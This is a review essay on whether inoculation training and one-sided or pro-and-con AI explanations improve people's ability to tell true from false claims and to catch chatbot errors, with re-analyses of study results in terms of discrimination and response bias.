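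| Experiment | People | Discrimination | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019 | about 14,200 | 0.17* | 0.40* |
| Basol, 2020 | 198 | 0.09 | 0.47* |
| Maertens, 2021, first experiment | 118 | 0.12 | 1.40* |
| Maertens, 2021, second experiment | 110 | 0.20 | 0.87* |
| Roozenbeek, 2022, first experiment | 1,216 | 0.02 | 0.37* |
| Iyengar, 2023 | 1,002 | 0.45* | 0.15* |
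| Leder, 2024, game alone | 2,558 in both Leder groups | −0.05 | 0.35* |
| Leder, 2024, game with feedback | | 0.06* | 0.16* |

Two more experiments by Roozenbeek and colleagues each used two sets of headlines. Across the four comparisons, discrimination improved by 0.05 to 0.16, and only one gain was significant.

The suspicion column overstates the game's effect, because some people become more suspicious just from rating headlines twice. In the first Maertens experiment, the control group, which did not play *Bad News*, shifted by 0.55, still far less than the players' 1.40.

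Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found only two clear exceptions to their conclusion, and they offered an explanation for the 2019 study. That study's researchers had made up the fake headlines, while the true ones had been widely reported. Players already rated the true headlines near the top of the scale before the game, which made it impossible to measure discrimination fairly.

The Iyengar study was harder to dismiss. It found a gain of 0.45, and its participants' ratings of true headlines were not near the top of the scale. The participants were adults recruited through Indian universities, and they rated Indian headlines, so perhaps the game worked better in that setting. But everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it. If the second set was easier, people would have seemed to improve even if the game had taught them nothing.

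### A second test with Indian participants

Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 people of Indian nationality, using Iyengar's headlines. Each set had six fake headlines and two true ones. This time 74 people began with one set and 76 with the other, so any difference in difficulty would cancel out. With both groups included, neither discrimination nor response bias changed significantly.

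The result is evidence against the idea that Indian players or Indian headlines explain the earlier gain. It is weaker evidence that the order of the headlines explains it. If Iyengar's second set was easier, people who saw the sets in Iyengar's order should have appeared to improve again. They became more suspicious but did not improve significantly, and a gain of 0.45 would have been hard to miss in a group of about 75. Something else about the two studies must have differed, perhaps the participants, whom Seabrooke and colleagues recruited through an online panel.

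They had also chosen their sample size to give a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30. They could easily have missed a gain of 0.10 or 0.15, the size most of the other experiments suggest.

### The reply from the inoculation researchers

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, including van der Linden, accepted that discrimination and bias need separate measures. Their paper, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2025), applied signal detection theory to a much larger body of data, pooling 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Some experiments tested games and others tested short videos. Both kinds of inoculation consistently improved discrimination between reliable and unreliable news, and neither made people more suspicious in general.

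In the plot central to their argument, which Stafford describes, the ROC curve for inoculated people is above the control groups' curve along its whole length.

Stafford finds this persuasive but not decisive, because all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If the group tends to use fake headlines with obvious, unrealistic signs of being fake, training could help people spot those headlines but be of little use elsewhere. Every experiment would share the flaw, so adding more of them would make the average more precise without making it more trustworthy.

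The two sides' results on discrimination differ less than their conclusions suggest. The table and the two experiments with paired sets of headlines contain eleven comparisons for people who only played the game, and discrimination improved in ten of them. Most of the changes were too small to be significant in a single experiment, but they are consistent with a slight real benefit. An analysis of 37,025 people could detect a benefit that an experiment with 150 people would probably miss.

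The results on suspicion are harder to reconcile. Suspicion also rose in ten of those eleven comparisons, usually by more than discrimination did, but Simchon and colleagues found no such increase. Their analysis included videos, which may not make people as wary as a game about manipulation does, and comparisons with a control group remove the suspicion that comes from taking a test twice. These differences might explain the disagreement, but on present evidence games may still make people more suspicious in general.

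### Other evidence on suspicion

Other meta-analyses have not settled the question. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint, pools data on 30,530 people from 30 experiments. It concludes that inoculation makes people stricter without improving their ability to tell true from false information, which is nearly the opposite of what Simchon and colleagues found. But most of these people were in control groups or received other treatments, such as media literacy lessons. According to the preprint's supplement, only 729 people in the main analysis and 2,711 in the extended one received inoculation. The preprint is therefore weak evidence against Simchon and colleagues' finding, which draws on 33 experiments on inoculation itself.

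The preprint's most useful result is that paying people for accurate judgements improved their discrimination but did not change their bias. Apparently, some people can tell true news from false better than their usual ratings suggest, but don't make the effort.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), was more favourable to inoculation. It combined 42 studies and found that inoculated people rated misinformation lower (d = −0.36) and real information higher (d = 0.20). If both figures were sound, they would be strong evidence against the claim that inoculation only makes people more suspicious.

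Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, argue that Lu and colleagues' averages for misinformation and real information are not sound. They count at least 11 studies in each average that did not belong there, mostly because the studies had measured something else. Those studies carried 36% of the weight in the misinformation average and 41% in the average for real information. Loughnan and colleagues also found implausible estimates of sample size. Lu and colleagues published a correction in August 2025 that clarified their methods but announced no change to these results. Neither average is safe to rely on until someone redoes the analysis.

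Critics of inoculation also cite *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes and colleagues, 2024). Hoes and colleagues collected new data in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, independently of the inoculation researchers, and found that people came to believe less in both false and true information. Stafford presents this as a second piece of evidence against inoculation. However, the study tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, none of which is inoculation in McGuire's sense. The results make it more plausible that inoculation also reduces belief in true information, but they do not demonstrate it.

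Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe a similar result from Clayton and colleagues, who gave people a general warning about misleading information on social media. The warning reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

### Recognising a technique and recognising a falsehood

Part of the dispute comes from the assumption behind technique training that manipulative writing and false content go together. They often do, but a true story can use emotional language, and a false one can be calm and well organised. If experimenters choose fake headlines that use the six techniques and true headlines that don't, a player who learns to recognise the techniques will be good at telling them apart in the experiment. How well that player does elsewhere depends on how often the techniques accompany falsehoods there.

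People must also notice the techniques without a prompt. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) accept that inoculated people are better at recognising techniques when researchers ask them to, but question whether they also do this spontaneously while scrolling (*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*).

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) addressed the first problem in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They catalogued the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined, then wrote a briefing on the strategies and how they tend to combine. They added a short reminder that a persuasion strategy does not by itself make a claim false. They randomly assigned 749 American adults to the full briefing, a partial version of it, a simple prompt to think about accuracy, or no briefing.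 Each person rated 20 claims, 7 true and 13 false, on a scale from 1 to 7.

The researchers' main measure was the gap between average ratings for true and false claims. The full briefing widened this gap by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. But Higham and colleagues showed that the gap is a poor measure of how well people tell true claims from false ones. The area under the ROC curve, another measure of this ability, rose from 0.76 to 0.80. This increase was just significant before correction for multiple comparisons, so it is only suggestive.

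The briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points for claims that people found unfamiliar, compared with 0.04 for familiar ones. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance. The briefing did not make people more suspicious of true claims, whose average rating was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups. However, a language model wrote every false claim, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so people may partly have been telling two styles of writing apart.

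Guo and colleagues also gave the briefings to language models. After learning the strategies without the reminder, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse at telling true claims from false ones when it reported having no reliable knowledge about them. It rated true claims lower but false claims no lower, so the gap between them fell from 0.88 to 0.44. Adding the reminder raised the gap to 1.96. The model's results show how knowledge of manipulation can turn into doubt about anything persuasive. Human participants did not become more suspicious of true claims even without the reminder, so the reminder may matter less for people.

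*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports that one inoculation, which encouraged people to attend to accuracy, made them slightly better at recognising false statements that favour delaying climate action (an effect of 0.11 standard deviations). It did not harm their judgement of true statements, but it also did not help them recognise false statements that support climate action.

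### Practice with feedback

Leder and colleagues (2024) tried to improve *Bad News* by adding practice exercises with feedback. In an experiment with 2,558 people, they compared this version with the game alone (last two rows of the table). People who only played the game discriminated slightly, but not significantly, worse afterwards and became considerably more suspicious. People who also did the exercises discriminated significantly better, and their suspicion rose less than half as much.

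A plausible reason is that a game about manipulation gives players many reasons to distrust what they read and never penalises them for distrusting something true. Feedback on a mixture of true and false items does penalise this, because players who call everything fake are repeatedly told they got the true items wrong.

The gain was only 0.06, however, which is tiny by any standard. Two further experiments by Leder and colleagues measured changes in discrimination of 0.06, which was not significant, and 0.19, which was. In the second of these, people became slightly *less* suspicious. Neither had a comparison group, so they can't show how much of the change came from the feedback. (The preprint on prebunking found no benefit from feedback as a treatment by itself, but only 57 people in its data had received it.)

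### What carries over to AI explanations

Inoculation normally comes before the misleading message, while an AI's objections arrive with its answer. The objections may still help despite this difference in timing. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) cites research in which "therapeutic" inoculation, given after people have seen the misinformation, also had some benefit. Protection also fades, though Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, argue that reminders can prolong it.

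A more serious difference is that people who write an inoculation already know which side is wrong. A health agency decides that a rumour is false, then presents it in a weakened form with a rebuttal. A chatbot produces objections to its own answer without this knowledge, which it would otherwise have used to give a better answer. If the answer is wrong, the chatbot may be weakening and rebutting a correct objection.

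Suppose a user has read the chatbot's case for the Sahara as the largest desert, including its poor reply to the objection about Antarctica. A week later, a friend who teaches geography tells the user that the right answer is Antarctica. The user has already seen this argument dismissed, much like the students who heard Lumsdaine and Janis's two-sided talk before the second speaker. A refutational explanation of a wrong answer could therefore mislead the user and also make them harder to correct later. This is an inference from experiments on human speakers, but it follows from what inoculation is supposed to do. An explanation that raises objections without answering them should carry less of this risk.

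Training people to spot manipulation techniques doesn't transfer easily to AI errors either. Chatbots tend to explain right and wrong answers in the same even tone, and a mistake in a calculus problem involves no trolling or fake accounts. Users would have to learn the signs of AI errors, such as a source that doesn't exist or a step that doesn't follow, and those signs may change with each new model.

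Two-sided AI explanations also risk making people suspicious in general. A chatbot that attaches objections to every answer resembles the general warning that Clayton and colleagues tested, because neither singles out the items that are false. A designer could borrow the reminder from Guo and colleagues and tell users that the system raises objections to right answers as well as wrong ones, so an objection is not a sign of error. Only an experiment with AI explanations could show whether this would help people weigh the objections or just lead them to skip that part of the explanation.

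Practice with feedback may be the easiest part to adapt. A company could give new users a set of questions with known answers, some of which the AI got wrong, and tell them after each decision whether they were right to accept or reject the AI's answer. Users would see when they had rejected a good answer as well as when they had accepted a bad one. But the questions that matter most to users are the ones they can't check, and practice can only prepare them for those, because feedback requires someone who knows the right answer.

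## What do one-sided AI explanations do to users' judgement?

Chatbots usually add a paragraph of supporting detail to their answers, so the practical alternative to a two-sided explanation is a one-sided explanation rather than a bare answer.

Before 2021, many studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations, but the AI was usually more accurate than the people, so blind trust could explain the gains. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate: judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. People who saw explanations were no more accurate than people who saw only the AI's confidence. For beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw reasons for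 the AI's recommendation accepted it more often whether it was right or wrong, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

The exception was book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were easy for people to spot, which may have taught them to rely on it less.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a simple two-sided format that highlighted the words supporting each of the AI's two most likely answers. In a pilot with beer reviews, it misled people less than one-sided highlights when the AI was wrong, but helped them less when the AI was right. This pattern is consistent with a shift in response bias. In the main experiment, the two formats did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

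### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the kind of explanation that chatbots write. They preregistered the experiment, recording their design and analysis plan before collecting data. The 308 participants, all American adults, each answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered four questions correctly and four incorrectly. Each response contained an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers had obtained the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was.

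Kim and colleagues did not report d' or c, but both follow from the shares of right answers (H) and wrong answers (F) that participants accepted.

| Theta's response | H | F | d' | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 | 52.6% |
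| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 | 51.5% |

A negative d' means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible from the start. The differences between rows matter more than the values themselves.

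Explanations mainly changed c, which fell by about 0.25 whether or not there were sources. People accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. The value of d' rose by less than 0.2 without sources and fell slightly with them, and neither change is large enough to rule out chance. Sources had the opposite effect. They raised d' by almost 0.5 without an explanation and by 0.27 with one, but hardly changed c. (Each person saw each kind of response only once, so these figures describe the group, not any individual.)

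Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. When responses had no sources, explanations of right answers scored 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers scored 5.51. Explanations also made participants less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it added one.

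The benefit of sources is harder to interpret, because people opened a link only about a quarter of the time and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them and about 20% when there were no links, but people who click may be more careful anyway. All the links also led to real and relevant pages, which users can't always expect.

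Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones.

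Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may just have been easier. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so it is impossible to tell whether contradictions help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones or make them doubt every answer. The same uncertainty applies to two-sided explanations.

In other experiments, including *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) and the one by Palod and colleagues, one-sided explanations also made people more willing to accept wrong answers.

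### Explanations written to persuade

If explanations work by persuading, more persuasive ones might do more harm. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Half predicted whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year, and half whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some got no explanation, while others got a neutral one, a persuasive one, or one that the researchers had requested in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". One explanation in this last style described a woman "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

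Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions, although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, even though they learned after every decision whether they had been right. The increase for persuasive explanations fell just short of significance, and propaganda had an even weaker effect.

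In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues looked separately at right and wrong predictions. Explanations increased acceptance of wrong predictions by at least as much as acceptance of right ones, which they interpret as a loss of discernment. But a shift in response bias alone could produce this pattern. Suppose people accept 85% of right predictions and 60% of wrong ones. If they became more willing to accept predictions but could still tell right from wrong equally well (the same d'), acceptance might rise to 90% for right predictions and 69% for wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong predictions rises more because it has more room to rise. If the AI is right 70% of the time, accuracy would improve by less than one percentage point, which would be very hard to detect. The experiment gives good evidence that explanations raised acceptance, but it doesn't establish that d' fell.

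Smyth and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made users more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. Two-sided explanations, including those of Palod and colleagues, are often longer than one-sided ones, so an experiment that doesn't match their length could mistake an effect of length for an effect of the second side. Smyth and colleagues also found that users were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording of explanations reflected the model's confidence. Designers could try changing the wording this way before adding a second side.

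### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people can avoid overrelying on AI because they choose whether to check its answers. They also argue that most explanations give people little reason to check.

Suppose someone has to find the way out of a maze, and an AI system has picked one of four exits. Accepting its choice takes no effort but will sometimes be a mistake. Solving the maze alone takes more effort as the maze gets larger. If the AI explains its choice, the person can also check the explanation, and the effort this takes depends on the explanation's form. In this account, people weigh each option's likely benefit against the effort it requires, though not necessarily consciously.

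An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking the AI's answer easy enough to be worthwhile. If the maze is easy, people can solve it about as quickly as they can check an explanation, so the explanation makes little difference. If the maze is hard but the explanation is also hard to follow, people are still tempted to accept the AI's choice. An explanation makes checking much more attractive only when the maze is hard and the explanation is easy to follow. A larger reward for the right answer should also encourage checking, because people lose more by making a mistake.

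Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five experiments with 731 people and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was either a highlighted route through the maze or a list of directions such as "left, up, right". Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but not in the smallest. It also made no clear difference in medium-sized mazes, where the researchers had expected a reduction. Written directions did no better than the AI's answer alone at any maze size. In another version, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw it. Overreliance was also lower when the bonus for a correct answer was 50 cents rather than one cent.

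The last experiment measured how much effort people thought an explanation saved. Participants chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment to estimate the amount at which each participant would find the two options equally attractive. People gave up more credits for highlights in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for highlights than for written directions.

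In an unplanned analysis, highlights also raised overall accuracy in the largest mazes. Because the AI was usually right, accuracy would probably have fallen if highlights had only made users more wary. The result therefore suggests that highlights helped users tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones.

The account may also explain why explanations failed in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that reviews were too easy to judge for explanations to save effort, while the explanations of LSAT answers were too difficult. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), a reanalysis of earlier experiments, adds that explanations in the review tasks added little useful information to people's own judgement. But in a task that involved detecting deception, all three types of explanation reliably improved decisions.

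But the effort of checking doesn't explain why one-sided explanations make people accept more wrong answers than they would with no explanation. If an explanation takes too much effort to check, people should behave as if it weren't there, as they did with the written maze directions. A likely difference is that "left, up, right" gives no reason to believe an answer, while a chatbot's paragraph can make an answer sound plausible to someone who checks none of it.

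The mazes were also unusual because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A chatbot's explanation may be easy to read but give the user no way to find the error. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely help people outperform an AI because the explanations don't help them verify the AI's answers. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI, in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than doing the task itself.

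### Questions that contain their own evidence

The most favourable result for one-sided text comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, six right and four wrong. Students who saw its explanations accepted 89% of the right answers and corrected 48% of the wrong ones, compared with 63% and 28% for students who saw only the answers. With explanations, students' overall accuracy was 72.5%, higher than the AI's 60%.

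A shift in response bias can't easily explain improvements on both right and wrong answers. The exact change in d' is unknown, because Cohen and colleagues counted a wrong answer as corrected only if the student also found the right one. But the students with explanations had a d' of at least 1.17. To match that, the students without explanations would have had to reject about 80% of the wrong answers while correcting only 28% of them.

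This fits the cost-of-checking account, since an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test the reasoning, and the students earned money for each correct answer. But there were only 20 students in each group and four wrong answers, so the result may depend on how obvious the flaws in those four explanations were. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors, which suggests that one was misreported. On visual puzzles, explanations from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not significantly improve accuracy compared with the answer alone.

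In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people were given claims to fact-check, an AI verdict on each claim and two documents of evidence. The evidence was separate from any explanation of the verdict but only a click away. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. Those who saw no explanation used 73% of right verdicts and 36% of wrong ones, while those who saw one used 76% and 39%. The differences were not significant, and d', a measure of how well participants told right verdicts from wrong ones, works out at 0.98 in both groups.

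Participants who saw an explanation of the AI's verdict read less: 57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who saw no explanation. A third group saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which pointed out where the evidence agreed or conflicted. This was the closest of the three conditions to a two-sided explanation, but the group's d' was 1.03, practically the same as in the other two groups.

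Easy access to evidence won't help a reader who doesn't know what is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people judging chains of reasoning with different kinds of error found omissions the hardest to detect. A one-sided case for the Sahara as the largest desert could rest entirely on true statements about its size and rainfall, so a reader could check each one and find no mistake. An objection that mentioned Antarctica would give the reader something to look up. But if the answer were already right, a weak objection would take just as long to read, with no error to find.

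## Do pro-and-con AI explanations help users catch errors?

The best reason to expect pro-and-con explanations to help comes from research on biased judgement. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued that several common biases arise because people don't consider that the opposite of what they believe might be true.

Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 people to test whether considering the opposite reduces bias. In one, people evaluated new evidence about capital punishment, on which they already had opinions. In the other, they looked for evidence about someone's personality after forming a first impression. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and led others to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments,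 considering the opposite reduced bias more than trying to be fair did. The effect of the materials is encouraging for AI explanations, because it suggests that people can benefit from an opposing case they didn't have to think of themselves.

However, less bias doesn't necessarily mean better discrimination. If people on both sides of an issue become less certain, their judgements move closer together even if they are no better at recognising good evidence. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, give two suggested reasons why considering the opposite works. One is that people rely less on how easily they can picture an outcome when they judge how likely it is. The other is that they become more uncertain. If uncertainty is the main reason, objections would raise c without changing d'.

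Three later experiments gave people an AI's arguments for and against an answer and measured separately how they responded when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

### Checking claims with GPT-3.5

Chenglei Si and colleagues ran the earliest of the three studies, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, in the summer of 2023 using GPT-3.5, which is now several generations out of date. They asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false, such as the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The claims came from a collection that people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool others, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

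Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, in one of five conditions, with only 16 people per condition. For every claim, a search system retrieved ten passages from Wikipedia and passed them to ChatGPT. In the one-sided condition, ChatGPT decided whether the claim was true and explained why in a short paragraph. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. In the two-sided condition, it wrote one paragraph on why the claim was true and another on why it was false, shown side by side. Neither paragraph replied to the other, so the format was nonrefutational. The remaining groups saw only the passages, the passages with a one-sided explanation, or the claim alone.

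People who read one-sided explanations judged 87% of claims correctly when ChatGPT was right, but only 35% when it was wrong. That 35% is worse than guessing and worse than the 49% people scored on the same kind of claim without help. People who read both sides judged 73% of claims correctly when ChatGPT's one-sided verdict was right and 56% when it was wrong. Both differences between the formats were statistically significant.

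Si and colleagues did not calculate d' or c, so the values below are new calculations from their published averages. A judgement counts as accepting ChatGPT's verdict if it agreed with that verdict, so H is people's accuracy when ChatGPT was right, and F is 100% minus their accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong.

| What people saw | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
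| One-sided explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 44% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

From one-sided to two-sided explanations, d' hardly changes and c rises by about half a point. People who read both sides agreed with ChatGPT much less often, but they were no better at telling when it was right. However, even if every judgement counts as independent, the sample is too small to rule out a gain or loss in d' of nearly 0.5.

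Agreeing less often lowered overall accuracy because ChatGPT was right 78% of the time. Weighting the two accuracy figures by that rate gives an overall accuracy of about 69% for people who read both sides. Si and colleagues report 74% for people who read one-sided explanations, and anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 78%. With a less reliable AI, people who read both sides could have been more accurate than those who read one-sided explanations.

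The change in c may not be an effect of the objections. One-sided explanations included ChatGPT's verdict, but two-sided explanations did not, so people who read both sides couldn't tell which one ChatGPT favoured and simply defer to it. Hiding the verdict might have produced the same shift without any objections. The d' values also include a baseline that didn't come from the explanations. People who saw only the claim had a d' of 0.25, because the claims ChatGPT got right were also somewhat easier for people. Only the part above 0.25 can come from the explanations, and that part is about the same for both kinds.

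The Wikipedia passages helped people at least as much as the two-sided explanations did. People who read the passages were right 79% of the time when ChatGPT was right and 54% of the time when it was wrong, and Si and colleagues found no significant advantage for the two-sided format in either case. Reading the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation. Adding the one-sided explanation to the passages mainly made people more willing to agree with ChatGPT and did not save them time.

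### Exam problems that users can't solve

Palod and colleagues published their experiment in May 2026. It used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the JEE Advanced, a very competitive entrance exam for Indian engineering institutes. The participants were high-school graduates, and unlike Si and colleagues, Palod's team told all of them the AI's answer.

Each person saw eight problems, four that the model DeepSeek R1 had answered correctly and four that it had answered incorrectly. They judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement, on top of a fixed payment. Anyone who claimed to immediately know the solution had to give their own answer before seeing R1's.

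The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Two groups also saw an explanation by a second model, DeepSeek V3, which gave either reasons for the answer or reasons for and against it. Another group saw R1's reasoning trace, the long working that the model writes before it answers, and the last group saw a summary of the trace. The published rates give these values of d' and c, which Palod and colleagues did not calculate themselves:

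| What people saw | H | F | d' | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 53.1% |
| Reasons for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 58.0% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 60.4% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 57.5% |

With the two-sided explanation, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone. Greater caution can't explain this, because it would have led them to accept fewer of both. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') rose by 0.38, while their overall tendency to accept answers (c) stayed almost the same.

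Palod and colleagues found that all four kinds of explanation gave a higher d' (a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones) than the answer alone, and that the reasoning trace's d' was slightly higher than the two-sided format's. These results contradict their conclusion that only the two-sided format genuinely improves this ability.

The claim rests on a different test, whether people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than they did with the answer alone. But the summary of the trace also passes this test, since it raised acceptance of right answers by 5.6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 3.2. The full trace hardly passes, even though it improved discrimination considerably, raising acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and leaving acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The test favours formats that don't change c, the overall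 tendency to accept or reject answers, so a format that makes people both more discerning and readier to accept answers can fail it.

Two-sided explanations didn't stand out on false trust either, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The rate was 40.9% with two-sided explanations, 41.9% to 43.9% with the other kinds of explanation, and 47.3% with the answer alone.

The comparison with explanations that give only reasons for the answer matters more in practice. Adding reasons against lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by 6. Users' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') rose by only 0.10, while their reluctance to accept answers (c) rose by 0.23. Based on the area under the ROC curve, users would find a randomly chosen right answer more convincing than a randomly chosen wrong one about 65 times in 100 with both sides, compared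 with 62 with one. The clearest effect of adding reasons against was to cancel the extra readiness to accept answers that one-sided explanations had created.

### Could the differences be chance?

The paper's appendix has significance tests for accuracy but not for d'. Accuracy is a reasonable substitute here because half the answers were right. In a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems, people who saw both sides were significantly more accurate than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032, meaning a difference this large would arise about 3% of the time if the two formats were equally good). They were not significantly more accurate than people who saw reasons for the answer (p = 0.46) or the reasoning trace (p = 0.93).

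People who saw both sides accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than people who saw only supporting reasons (p = 0.017). They also accepted fewer right answers, although that difference was not significant (p = 0.11). Users would show both changes if they had only become more cautious about accepting answers in general.

Neither of the two significant results is secure. Palod and colleagues compare the two-sided format with four others on each of these outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one comparison will look significant by chance. A standard correction for four comparisons would require p to be below 0.0125, and neither result meets that threshold. In a simpler comparison in the appendix, which doesn't adjust for people and problems, accuracy is 7.3 percentage points higher with the two-sided format than with the answer alone. The 95% confidence interval runs from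 −2.6 to 17.0, so the data are also compatible with a small loss.

The same is true of the d' values. If every judgement counts as independent, the 95% interval for the difference in d' is about −0.1 to 0.9 between the two-sided format and the answer alone, and about −0.4 to 0.6 between the two-sided and one-sided formats. An experiment of this design would need well over a thousand people per condition to detect a difference of 0.10 reliably.

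The choice of problems adds to the uncertainty. Everyone saw the same four problems and another four drawn at random, so half of all judgements concern the same four answers, two right and two wrong. If the objections to one of those wrong answers happened to be especially good, the two-sided format would look better overall. The two-sided explanations could also be twice as long as the one-sided ones, which may account for part of any difference.

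### Arguments followed by a conversation

Neither of these experiments let people ask the AI questions, as chatbot users can. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) let people read arguments for both answers and then question the model. They were interested in scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They worried that supervisors who know a capable system's answer will tend to look for reasons to agree with it.

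In the first of their two studies, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The methods section lists the model as GPT-3.5, but the introduction to the study lists it as GPT-4. The researchers had already asked the model each question directly and recorded its "guess", which was right for exactly three of the four questions each person saw. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

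Participants first gave their own answer, and were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Half of them then read the model's argument for each of the two answers. After that, everyone could ask the model anything, including the original question, before giving a final answer and estimating how likely it was to be right. They spent about seven minutes on each question.

Participants who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time at the end, compared with 69% for those who had not. The arguments did not significantly improve either accuracy or the probability that people gave to the correct answer, which were the benefits that Recchia and colleagues had predicted. The model's own guesses were right 75% of the time, so people in both groups would have done at least as well, on average, by accepting every one. (Only the group without the arguments did significantly worse than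 the model.)

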